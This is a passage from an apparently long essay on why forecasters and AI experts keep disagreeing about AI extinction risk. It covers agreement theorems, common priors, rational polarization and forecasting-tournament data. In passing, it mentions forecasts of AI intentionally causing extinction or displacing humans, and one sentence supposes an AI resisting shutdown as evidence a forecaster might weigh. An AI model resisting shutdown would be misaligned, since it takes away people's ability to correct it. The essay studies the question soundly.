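| 3 | Anna | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Ben | 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

After step 2, Anna and Ben know each other's numbers and still disagree. Those numbers are not yet common knowledge in the required sense, because Ben thinks Anna may be about to change hers. If she had seen {4,5,6}, she would have learned from his 1/2 that the state was 4 and become certain. Instead, she repeats 1/3 at step 3. Ben learns from this that she didn't see {4,5,6}, and he lowers his number to 1/3.

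An unchanged forecast can therefore be informative if the forecaster has heard the other side's arguments. Five of the 11 concerned participants in 2023 ended with the same forecast they started with. A skeptic who trusted their reasoning should have taken this as a sign that they had already accounted for most of what was in the skeptics' best arguments. The concerned participants could have drawn the same conclusion about skeptics who barely changed their forecasts.

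The process can also look like stubbornness for a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite series of announcements could open a rational conversation. The exception is a claim of certainty, meaning a probability of 0 or 1. If the other person doesn't agree with it at once, at least one of them isn't reasoning as the theory requires. The tournament's lowest forecast for AI extinction by 2030 was zero at every stage. If that was a literal zero, everyone else should have adopted it or concluded that someone had made a mistake.

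Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Anna and Ben settle on 1/3 for something false. It also doesn't always use everything the two people know. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private. Each puts the chance that the dice match at 1/6, and announcing this reveals nothing, so they agree immediately. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the dice matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in that almost any small change to the prior makes the announcements reveal as much as pooling the evidence would. With slightly uneven dice, each announced probability would reveal the roll. But a person would struggle to infer a roll from an announcement of 16.8%, and a probability about AI risk could reflect a far wider range of evidence, so in practice people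 need to share their reasons.

### How long agreement takes

People might still disagree because the conversation they would need is impossibly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), began with roughly that conjecture and proved something close to the opposite. Two people with a common prior who take turns stating their estimates will come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after at most

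$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. To have a 75% chance of agreeing within 25 percentage points, two people need at most 64 messages. For a 90% chance of agreeing within 10 points, they need at most 1,000.

The proof tracks the average square of a person's estimate over all states, weighted by prior probability. Learning something can raise this average but never lower it. If the listener's new estimate has at least a $\delta$ chance of differing from the speaker's by more than $\varepsilon$, the listener's average is higher than the speaker's was by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and the chance of such a disagreement must fall below $\delta$ before $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages have been sent.

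For an event with a low prior probability $p$, the limit is tighter. The average starts at $p^2$ or higher and can't exceed $p$, which leaves room for only $p(1-p)/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. Suppose two people share a 10% prior for AI catastrophe and exchange 100 announcements. The chance that they are more than 20 points apart at every stage is then at most about 2%. With only ten announcements, it is at most about 22%, so two people who seldom restate their forecasts could stay that far apart through bad luck.

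Aaronson's result assumes that the two people share a prior, know how each other's knowledge varies from state to state, and report honestly. It also measures the probability of success by their own prior, so it shows only that both should expect to agree when they enter the conversation. If their shared prior is badly wrong about the world, agreement may take much longer. The theorem also measures agreement in percentage points, which is a weak standard for rare events. In the tournament, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so by a standard of three points the two groups already agreed before anyone spoke.

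A short conversation can still require a lot of computation. Aaronson devised a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners so well that no observer could tell the difference. The computation doesn't grow with how much they know, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap between their estimates and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of a larger gap. For agreement within 25 points with a 75% chance, that expression is 262,144, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

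### Foreseeing which way someone will disagree

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questioned how far Aumann's theorem applies to real arguments, since they seldom reach a point where everyone is sure that nobody will change their mind again. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves a version that applies in the middle of a conversation. It shows that if people share a prior, nobody can publicly predict the direction in which another person's future estimate will differ from their own.

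The word "publicly" is essential, as Anna and Ben show. When Anna first announces 1/3, she knows that Ben must have seen {1,2,3,4} and will answer 1/2, so she can privately foresee that his estimate will be higher than hers. If she says so, Ben can infer that she has seen {1,2,3}, because if she had seen {4,5,6}, she would have expected his answer to average 1/6, below her own. He then answers 1/3 instead of 1/2, so announcing her prediction makes it false.

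Aaronson illustrates the idea with two friends discussing whether useful quantum computers will exist by 2050. One says 5% and the other replies 90%. People would normally expect the first friend to move to 10% or 15% out of politeness. Under the theory, the second should expect the first's next estimate to average 90%. (Aaronson's formal statement covers the second friend's private expectation too. That is too strong, as Anna's case shows, but his limit on the number of messages doesn't rely on it.)

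The 2023 collaboration did not fit this pattern. Pairing each of its 11 skeptics with each of its 11 concerned participants gives 121 pairs. The concerned participant's opening forecast was higher in every pair, as expected given that the organizers had sorted people by opinion. After eight weeks of discussion, the concerned participant's forecast was still higher in every pair, as anyone could have predicted on the first day.

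*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews the agreement theorems and finds that they hold even if people aren't certain of each other's honesty, don't know every logical truth and are biased, as long as part of each mind tries to correct for the bias. Cowen and Hanson compare such a person to a company whose chief executive knows the employees are unreliable and discounts what they report. Yet in everyday life people constantly disagree in predictable directions and aren't embarrassed by it. Cowen and Hanson think the best explanation is that people assume, without needing evidence, that they reason better than others.

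"Are Disagreements Honest?", by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, defines a disagreement as dishonest when it comes from breaking standards that a person applies to others. Cowen and Hanson argue that people do condemn self-favoring assumptions in others, for example in a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest. People mostly hide this failing from themselves, so nobody need be lying. By a rough calculation, if one in 10,000 of two billion people were free of this failing, and everyone had 100 long conversations, there should be about 1,000 pairs who have stopped disagreeing on such matters, but Cowen and Hanson know of none.

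That last step is weak, because nobody has looked for such pairs. The broader argument also fits the AI studies less well than it fits two strangers arguing about politics, because each group has some evidence for trusting itself. Superforecasters have scored records showing that they forecast short-run events unusually well, and AI researchers know the technology. Cowen and Hanson would answer that the two groups should also pool what they know about who is more reliable. If Mary has good eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give more weight to what Mary saw. But the tournament found no relation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so its scores couldn't show which group was more reliable about that risk.

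### The dispute over common priors

Cowen and Hanson agree that the results don't survive if people have different priors. The question is then whether rational people can have them.

Aumann and the economist John Harsanyi took the strictest position, that rational people with the same information would always have the same beliefs. The usual argument is that differences in belief ought to come from differences in information. If two jurors heard identical evidence and reached different verdicts because of their personalities, we would think less of both verdicts.

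In 1995, the economist Stephen Morris reviewed the arguments for the assumption and concluded that rationality alone doesn't require it. Cowen and Hanson mention an objection from game theory, that a situation can have several stable outcomes, each involving different expectations about how people will act. They reply that the players' expectations still match within any one outcome.

Faruk Gul, in a 1998 exchange with Aumann, questioned what the prior is. In most real cases there was never a time when both people lacked all their private information. A theorist reconstructs the prior from each person's current beliefs, so it describes what they would think in a state of ignorance that neither was ever in. Gul saw no clear reason why the two reconstructed priors should match. Aumann replied that the common prior is an idealization and should be judged by whether it is useful, even though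 it is literally false of human beings.

Part of Gul's objection has a technical answer. Work by Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg defines a common prior without referring to an earlier stage. People's beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet that they would all, as a matter of common knowledge, expect to profit from. Suppose a ticket costs five cents and pays a dollar if AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end of the 2023 study, the median concerned participant would have valued it at 20 cents and the median skeptic at about a tenth of a cent. If we ignore the difficulty of collecting after a catastrophe, the concerned participant would buy the ticket from the skeptic, and both would expect to profit. If their beliefs were common knowledge, the two couldn't have had a common prior.

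*Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) poses a different challenge to people who accept that their priors differ. It asks them to consider where those priors came from. Something caused you to have your prior and someone else to have theirs. If you think it could just as easily have been the other way around, you have no reason to favor your own. Hanson argues that you would need some basis for thinking that the process that produced your prior was better at tracking the truth.

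A prior on AI catastrophe is unlikely to be inborn, so it must come from a general disposition or from experience. Superforecasters can point to years of scored questions on which dramatic change usually didn't happen, while the concerned participants can point to years of AI systems doing things that critics had thought out of reach. Each group can therefore explain why it thinks its own prior is more reliable, and Hanson says this kind of dispute about origins must lie behind different priors. Neither group need be favoring itself arbitrarily, though that doesn't make both of them right.

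Aaronson came to think that the common prior is the assumption to give up. He asks what could determine a prior that fixes a person's opinions about everything. Shared human genes can't, because a complete prior would have to allow for the possibility that you had been an extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial's would have to allow for being you. Mathematics might supply one, for instance by giving more probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could generate, but the relative probabilities of about equally complex events would then depend on the choice of programming language. He also objects that calculating what you would believe under someone else's prior is very different from adopting it. He doesn't conclude that all priors are equally good, since that would make it possible to justify almost any belief.

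*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends Aaronson's framework to groups whose members start from different priors. The members first exchange enough information to build a common prior, then condition on it. The number of steps in the first stage can grow with the size of the group and of the problem, whereas Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on how much people know. Even the second stage has a worst-case bound proportional to the seventh power of the number of people. For 22 participants, that power is about 2.5 billion.

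### How the AI risk studies measure up

The studies came fairly close to common knowledge of opinions. The forum and calls in 2023 and the final stage in 2022 gave people a good view of what the other side thought, though some participants in 2022 barely took part. Strict common knowledge may be impossible for human beings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker versions that theorists have developed for such cases. In one, by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, everyone believes something with probability at least $p$, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone does, and so on. If two people's estimates are common belief in this sense, the estimates can differ by at most $2(1-p)$.

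Cowen and Hanson present such results as a sign that small doubts permit only small disagreements. For rare events, though, a small disagreement in percentage points can be a very large one in odds. The gap of 2.62 points between the tournament's medians for AI extinction is within the limit even if $p$ is 98.6%. The final gap of 19.9 points in 2023 is within it if $p$ is 90%. Both gaps are therefore compatible with slight doubts about what others believed, but the theorem doesn't show that such doubts are likely to produce them.

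The participants probably came close to honesty as well. They had little to gain from misreporting, although a few skeptics admitted to rounding up. Believing that others reason well is a separate condition. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that among the unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof are that it is common knowledge which prior people share and that everyone updates on it correctly. No group of people meets these conditions. In 2022, some participants openly doubted their teammates' competence, and others probably did so privately.

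An experiment in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) shows that this doubt can sustain disagreement. Participants had enough information to reach agreement, but they went on disagreeing even though they all knew that they disagreed. They used information properly when they received it directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from what other people did. Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute this to excessive skepticism about other people's decision-making. A forecast is also information filtered through someone else's judgment, so forecasters may have given the other side's median much less weight than they should have. (Whether a person ought to move toward an equally capable opponent is a further question.) But people in the AI studies also explained their reasons at length, and they still didn't update much.

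Participants in the studies clearly reasoned imperfectly. The 2023 forecasts included a typo and an answer to a misread question, and one median more than halved when people thought for an hour instead of ten minutes. But imperfect reasoning excuses their disagreement less than it seems to. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who would like to be ideal reasoners with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. Provided they agree that their estimates pass some easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a subject only if they also knowingly disagree about how large someone's average error is. A dispute about AI between such people would therefore rest on a dispute about who makes bigger mistakes, and no private information about the world bears on that.

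Of the conditions the theorems assume, the studies most clearly lacked a common prior. Nobody tried to establish one, and people's estimates of AI risk correlated with their estimates of other risks, which suggests that they brought a general outlook with them. People with different priors can take in the same evidence and still disagree as much as before, or in some circumstances more.

Agreement theorems bear most directly on the simplest explanation of the small movement, which is that superforecasters and AI experts merely knew different things. This explanation implies that the participants had a common prior and differed only in what they had seen. Sethi and Yildiz (2009) observe in *Public Disagreement* that disagreement that comes only from differences in information should end in convergence once that information is public. The participants in the 2023 project didn't converge, which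 makes this explanation less plausible. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, much of it on material chosen to give them what the other side knew, and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points.

That result is evidence against the assumptions taken together, but it doesn't show which of them failed. People with a common prior and different information could still fail to converge if they distrusted one another's reasoning or couldn't follow it. But the distrust would have to be strong enough to outweigh both the arguments they heard in full and the numbers they saw. *Rational Dialogues* also leaves open the possibility that agreement would have come in the ninth week, though that would be a strange coincidence in a group of 22 people. Different information may explain part of the original gap, but it can't explain most of what remained after eight weeks unless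 the participants were very poor at learning from one another.

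## How different starting assumptions keep honest reasoners apart

A forecaster decides what a new AI incident is evidence for by relying on a background theory, her general picture of how technology, institutions and accidents work. Two forecasters with different background theories can give the same incident opposite likelihood ratios, so both can update correctly and end up further apart.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both correctly see that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

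### When the same evidence should push people apart

When two people who disagree see the same evidence and both become more confident, psychologists have often treated this polarization as proof of irrational thinking. In a well-known 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one concluding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Afterward, supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents believed in it less.

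Jern and colleagues worked out when Bayes' rule allows two people to move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. The two people agree on every conditional probability that describes how the evidence arises, and differ only in their priors. If everything that affects the evidence does so through the hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, because they share a likelihood ratio. If some other factor also affects the evidence, they can move in opposite directions. Suppose high cholesterol points to one disease in patients with low blood sugar and to a different disease in patients with high blood sugar. Two doctors who make different guesses about a patient's blood sugar will draw opposite conclusions from the same cholesterol test.

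The proof also rules out something that sounds more reasonable than polarization. When two people agree on what a fact means, they can't rationally meet in the middle over it, with one going up and the other down. A skeptic should rise and a concerned participant fall in response to the same fact only if they interpret it differently. (An exchange can still bring people together by giving each of them facts that only the other had.)

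Jern and colleagues also checked that polarization doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. They simulated pairs of ideal reasoners with random probabilities, using the structures that allow beliefs to move in opposite directions, and between 5% and 12% of the pairs moved further apart.

### An invented example with two theories

In an invented case, Nadia and Paul both think there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. They then learn that an AI system did something dangerous during a test and that engineers caught and fixed the problem.

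There are two theories about such incidents. According to the symptom theory, they come from deeper problems, so they are twice as likely if the risk is high. According to the vigilance theory, they show that developers are looking for faults and fixing them, so they are half as likely if the risk is high. Nadia gives the symptom theory a 90% chance of being right and Paul gives it 10%. Both think the level of risk is unrelated to which theory is right.

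| Chance of such an incident in a given year | If the risk is high | If the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom theory | 40% | 20% |
| Vigilance theory | 20% | 40% |

Nadia's probability of seeing the incident is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38 if the risk is high and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22 if it is low. Her likelihood ratio is 0.38/0.22, or about 1.73, which raises her probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 16%. Paul's two numbers are reversed, so his likelihood ratio is about 0.58 and his probability that the risk is high falls from 10% to about 6%.

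More evidence of the same kind pushes their forecasts further apart. Suppose they keep watching for a long time and find that such incidents happen in 40% of years. Only two combinations fit that record: the symptom theory with high risk, and the vigilance theory with low risk. Nadia originally gave each of these a probability of 9%, so she ends with a 50% probability of high risk. Paul gave them 1% and 81%, so he ends at about 1%. They started with identical forecasts, saw the same evidence and made no mistakes. To agree, they would need evidence about the theories themselves, such as whether industries that report many small incidents go on to have fewer disasters.

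Something like this may happen with real people. In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger. They claim only that the results don't rule out this explanation.

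An online experiment tested whether background beliefs change how people read evidence by giving 417 people a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. The background statistics determined whether the results should make someone more or less certain of their first diagnosis. Among people reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response in the same situation was to become less certain. So background beliefs affect how people read evidence, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but many individuals get it wrong.

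### Disagreement that survives unlimited evidence

A classic result in statistics holds that people who see the same endless stream of evidence will eventually agree, even if their priors were very different. It assumes that nobody started by ruling out the truth and that everyone knows how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) relaxed the second assumption. They proved that, for every model in which people know these probabilities, adding an arbitrarily small amount of the right kind of uncertainty about what the observations mean can make both people almost sure that they will end up disagreeing substantially. Each is nearly certain of finding the truth but can't be nearly certain that the other will.

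One example shows why it is sensible to be somewhat uncertain about what evidence means. If inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, this looks like proof of a secret weapons program, but if they find it everywhere they look, faulty instruments are the more likely explanation.

In the main example from Acemoglu and colleagues, agreement breaks down if people allow a fair chance of large surprises about how the evidence behaves, but survives if they treat such surprises as vanishingly rare, as a normal distribution does. They also proved that when the uncertainty is very small, the two people come close to agreement for a long middle period before drifting apart. Superforecasters and AI experts have never come close to agreement on extinction. Either they have seen too little relevant evidence for that period to begin, or they differ a great deal about what the evidence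 means.

In this model, people come to agree about what they will observe next while still disagreeing about the underlying truth. The 2022 tournament was a little like this, in that participants nearly agreed about the next few years of AI progress but not about extinction.

### Whether polarization can be rational when people see it coming

Nadia can't predict which way she will move. If the year passes without an incident, she should fall to about 8%, but an incident would raise her forecast, so her expected future forecast is still 10%. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that the standard models, including the one by Jern and colleagues, fail here because real people often can predict how their opinions will change. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between studying at Oxford and Harvard. He had no view on a dispute that divided the two departments,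 but he could have predicted that his opinion would depend on which one he joined.

Dorst's solution is that evidence can be ambiguous, so that a reasonable person is unsure how to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle with some letters missing, where you have to judge whether any word fits. If you find a word, you know the answer. If you don't, there may be none or you may have missed it, so Dorst thinks you should stay near 50%. Suppose half the puzzles have a solution and you find half of the solutions. You will go to 100% a quarter of the time. If you drop only to 45% the rest of the time, your average confidence that a puzzle has a solution rises from 50% to about 59%. Over many puzzles, you will become confident that most have solutions, even though you could expect each attempt to make you more accurate. Dorst thinks people similarly find it easier to spot flaws in arguments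 against what they already believe.

One objection is that people who know they find only half of the solutions should lower their confidence that a solution exists to 33% when they find nothing, which brings the average back to 50%. Dorst would answer that people can't be sure how well they have handled the evidence, so they can't make the correction exactly. That seems a fair defense of someone working on a puzzle alone, but it is weaker for the 2023 participants, who spent eight weeks with opponents eager to point out what they had missed.

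In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst accepts that standard models can explain why disagreement persists, which is the puzzle in the AI studies. Nobody reports that the two sides in those studies moved apart, so the dispute over whether standard models can explain polarization matters less for AI risk.

### What the two sides assumed in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the disagreements in the 2023 collaboration were not specifically about AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, that technologies take a long time to spread, and that people respond to danger. Concerned participants tended to start from what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this standard to the claim that humanity will die out after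 surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that humanity will survive alongside something much smarter.

A participant, Teshi, described the same difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. With four independent items, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second about 94%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the results differ only because the two groups start with different assumptions about which outcome will happen unless something prevents it.

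Neither historical comparison is clearly the right one, and Wesley, a concerned participant, argued that this should make people wary of extremely confident starting points. His argument challenges the skeptics more than the concerned group. If a skeptic thinks the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 50% when the comparison with displaced species is apt, they can give that comparison at most a 0.2% chance of being apt and stay at 0.1% overall. That is very confident for a question this unclear. A concerned participant at 25% can give a little weight to the slow-change view and barely change their estimate. The skeptics' best answer is that the comparison could be apt but the displacement could take centuries, and many of them seem to believe this.

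If background theories explain the gap between the two camps, the camps should also interpret the same events differently. The results are mixed. The organizers asked participants what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten (five concerned participants and five skeptics) thought this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight (six concerned participants and two skeptics) thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that AI useful enough to cause it would also be dangerous. This is close to the disagreement between Nadia and Paul, but here people within each camp disagreed with each other.

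On nine of the candidate cruxes, the concerned participants all agreed on whether the event would make them more or less worried. The skeptics were more divided and more likely to say that an event wouldn't change their forecast. This suggests that the concerned participants shared a fairly detailed theory of how AI leads to catastrophe, while the skeptics mostly shared doubts about it.

The organizers calculated that learning the answers to some questions would widen the gap between skeptics and concerned participants. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of existential risk by 2030. For a typical pair, the expected gap grew from 30 percentage points to about 33. The skeptic's estimate would not change either way, while the concerned participant's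 would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The expected gap would have stayed at 30 points if calculated using only the concerned participant's probability that the researchers would change their minds. It grew only because the organizers' formula also gave weight to the skeptic's view that the researchers almost certainly would not.

### The same dangers at different dates

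Both sides expected powerful AI this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The organizers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

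| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30% because each is a separate median.)

Rosenberg and colleagues present this as substantial evidence that the two sides disagree less over longer periods and about a broader set of harms. Which of these two changes seems to matter depends on the scale. In log odds, the gap was more than 5 for existential catastrophe by 2100, about 1.9 after the other bad outcomes were added, and about 0.4 after the period was also extended to a thousand years. In percentage points, adding the other outcomes left a gap of about 27, slightly larger than before, and only the longer period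 reduced it, to 10.

The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power relative to humans as humans now have relative to other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, though three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". So the typical skeptic also expected AI to gain something like that degree of power, but about four centuries later. Some participants didn't think such a shift would necessarily be bad.

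The skeptics expected a delay mostly because of the steps between a capable AI and a powerful one. They said that some important tasks would still require humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned participants gave 4%.

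Timing doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since in the survey after the 2022 tournament a sixfold gap remained even when people assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The two sides also differ on what goals they expect AI systems to have. The median concerned participant put the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.02%. Many skeptics thought an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no good reason to think those were more likely than any of the countless other goals it could have. Skeptics were sometimes more worried about people misusing AI. They gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a collapse in well-being this century, compared with 2% among concerned participants.

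### Sorting the premises of public arguments

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the source of the disagreement by using language models to analyze what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each guest's case into premises, including unstated ones, and labeled each as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment. They then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the disagreements in each pair that led to the others.

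| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often the type came up |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remaining share of disagreements. Guests talked about current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively rarely. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction is unacceptable and roughly agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

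Koçak and colleagues think the central dispute is between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists see it as a process that can produce abilities and failures no one foresaw. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* used only four types of premise (definitional, factual, causal and moral) and also concluded that moral values weren't a major source of disagreement about existential risk.

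This fits the idea that people agree on many facts but disagree about what they imply, since how someone interprets a test result depends on background assumptions such as whether a system's makers can foresee its behavior. The evidence is limited, though, because podcast guests are speaking to an audience, and their public arguments may not be the reasons they hold their views. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that is little evidence that the models classified the disagreements correctly. The analysis also had no category for differences in how much people trust historical comparisons, so it couldn't have found the deeper difference that Rosenberg and colleagues describe.

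### Whether "different priors" can excuse any belief

The political scientist John Bullock, who studied how Bayesian reasoners learn, concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. If so, someone could defend any forecast, however strange, by appealing to a suitable prior, and differences in priors would explain very little about why forecasters disagree.

Bayes' rule does forbid some ways of updating. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red after every spin, whether it lands on red, black or green. No set of priors makes that rational. Similarly, a concerned participant who would be more worried if an AI resisted shutdown must be less worried if tests keep finding that AIs don't, and a skeptic who is reassured when predictions of disaster fail must be more worried when they come true. The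 2023 participants nearly always met this requirement, but it is easy to meet, even for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion.

Background theories face a harder test when they make predictions that people can check, and the results can weaken them. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters to what then happened on AI benchmarks. If we treat that as a likelihood ratio of 2.5 against the view that AI changes slowly, someone who was 90% sure of that view should now be about 78% sure. This calculation is rough, and fast progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about whether AI will want to harm anyone.

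The hardest problem is that nobody measured these assumptions before the exchanges began. Rosenberg and colleagues identified the two worldviews by reading what participants wrote, already knowing which side each person was on, which makes it easy to find a worldview that fits each side. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of opinions on climate change, fitted models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data to identify what drives polarization. But a model with enough adjustable probabilities can match many patterns after the fact. A better study would ask people beforehand which historical comparisons they trust and what various events would mean to them, then check whether the answers predict who updates when the events occur.

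The 2023 collaboration accidentally included one such test, and the result counts against the explanation. Several concerned participants lowered their forecasts after policy news of a kind they had not expected to move them much. If a settled background theory had determined how they interpreted such news, they should have predicted its effect on their forecasts.

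## Why near-term evidence does not settle the dispute

An event favors one forecaster's view over another's only if the first forecaster thought the event more likely. Suppose a worried researcher and a skeptic agree that AI will probably write long, bug-free programs by 2030. If it does, the researcher will see another step toward systems that nobody can control, and the skeptic will see the useful tool they expected. Because both predicted it, the result doesn't help an onlooker decide which of them to believe.

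In the 2023 collaboration, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 70%. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also often agreed about short-run AI developments.

### The 38 questions with known answers

Groups with similar median forecasts can still disagree about how likely surprises are, and AI progress turned out to be surprising. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that experts and forecasters had assigned to the actual results on four measures of AI ability.

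| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

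On climate technology, by contrast, experts were further from the truth than superforecasters because they expected faster change. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

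A skeptic can therefore read the study as evidence that the world usually changes slowly, and a concerned reader can reply that AI was the exception. The concerned reader has the better argument about AI, since all four AI results favor the experts. But these results are far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. The true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result, which is 2 to 4.

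Even the higher figure would not close the gap on catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster was 90% sure that AI would progress slowly, and put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, which are the medians the institute's expert panel gave in 2026. Her overall estimate would be 2.8%. A likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises it to about 3.7%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to about 9%. The evidence should therefore have multiplied her estimate by about 1.3 to 3.2. In 2022, the experts' median for AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. The experts had also underestimated AI progress and had reason to raise their own estimates, so some of the gap would remain.

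The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Most years without a dramatic event will provide similarly weak evidence.

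### How much an answer is worth

The 2023 organizers needed a way to score which questions would change people's minds. A question is a poor crux if its answer would not affect the forecaster's view of catastrophe, or if the answer could affect that view greatly but is almost certain in advance. The value of information (VOI) accounts for both problems.

Call the crux $C$ and existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 $U$. The measure starts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change from a probability $p$ to a probability $q$:

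$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q\log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

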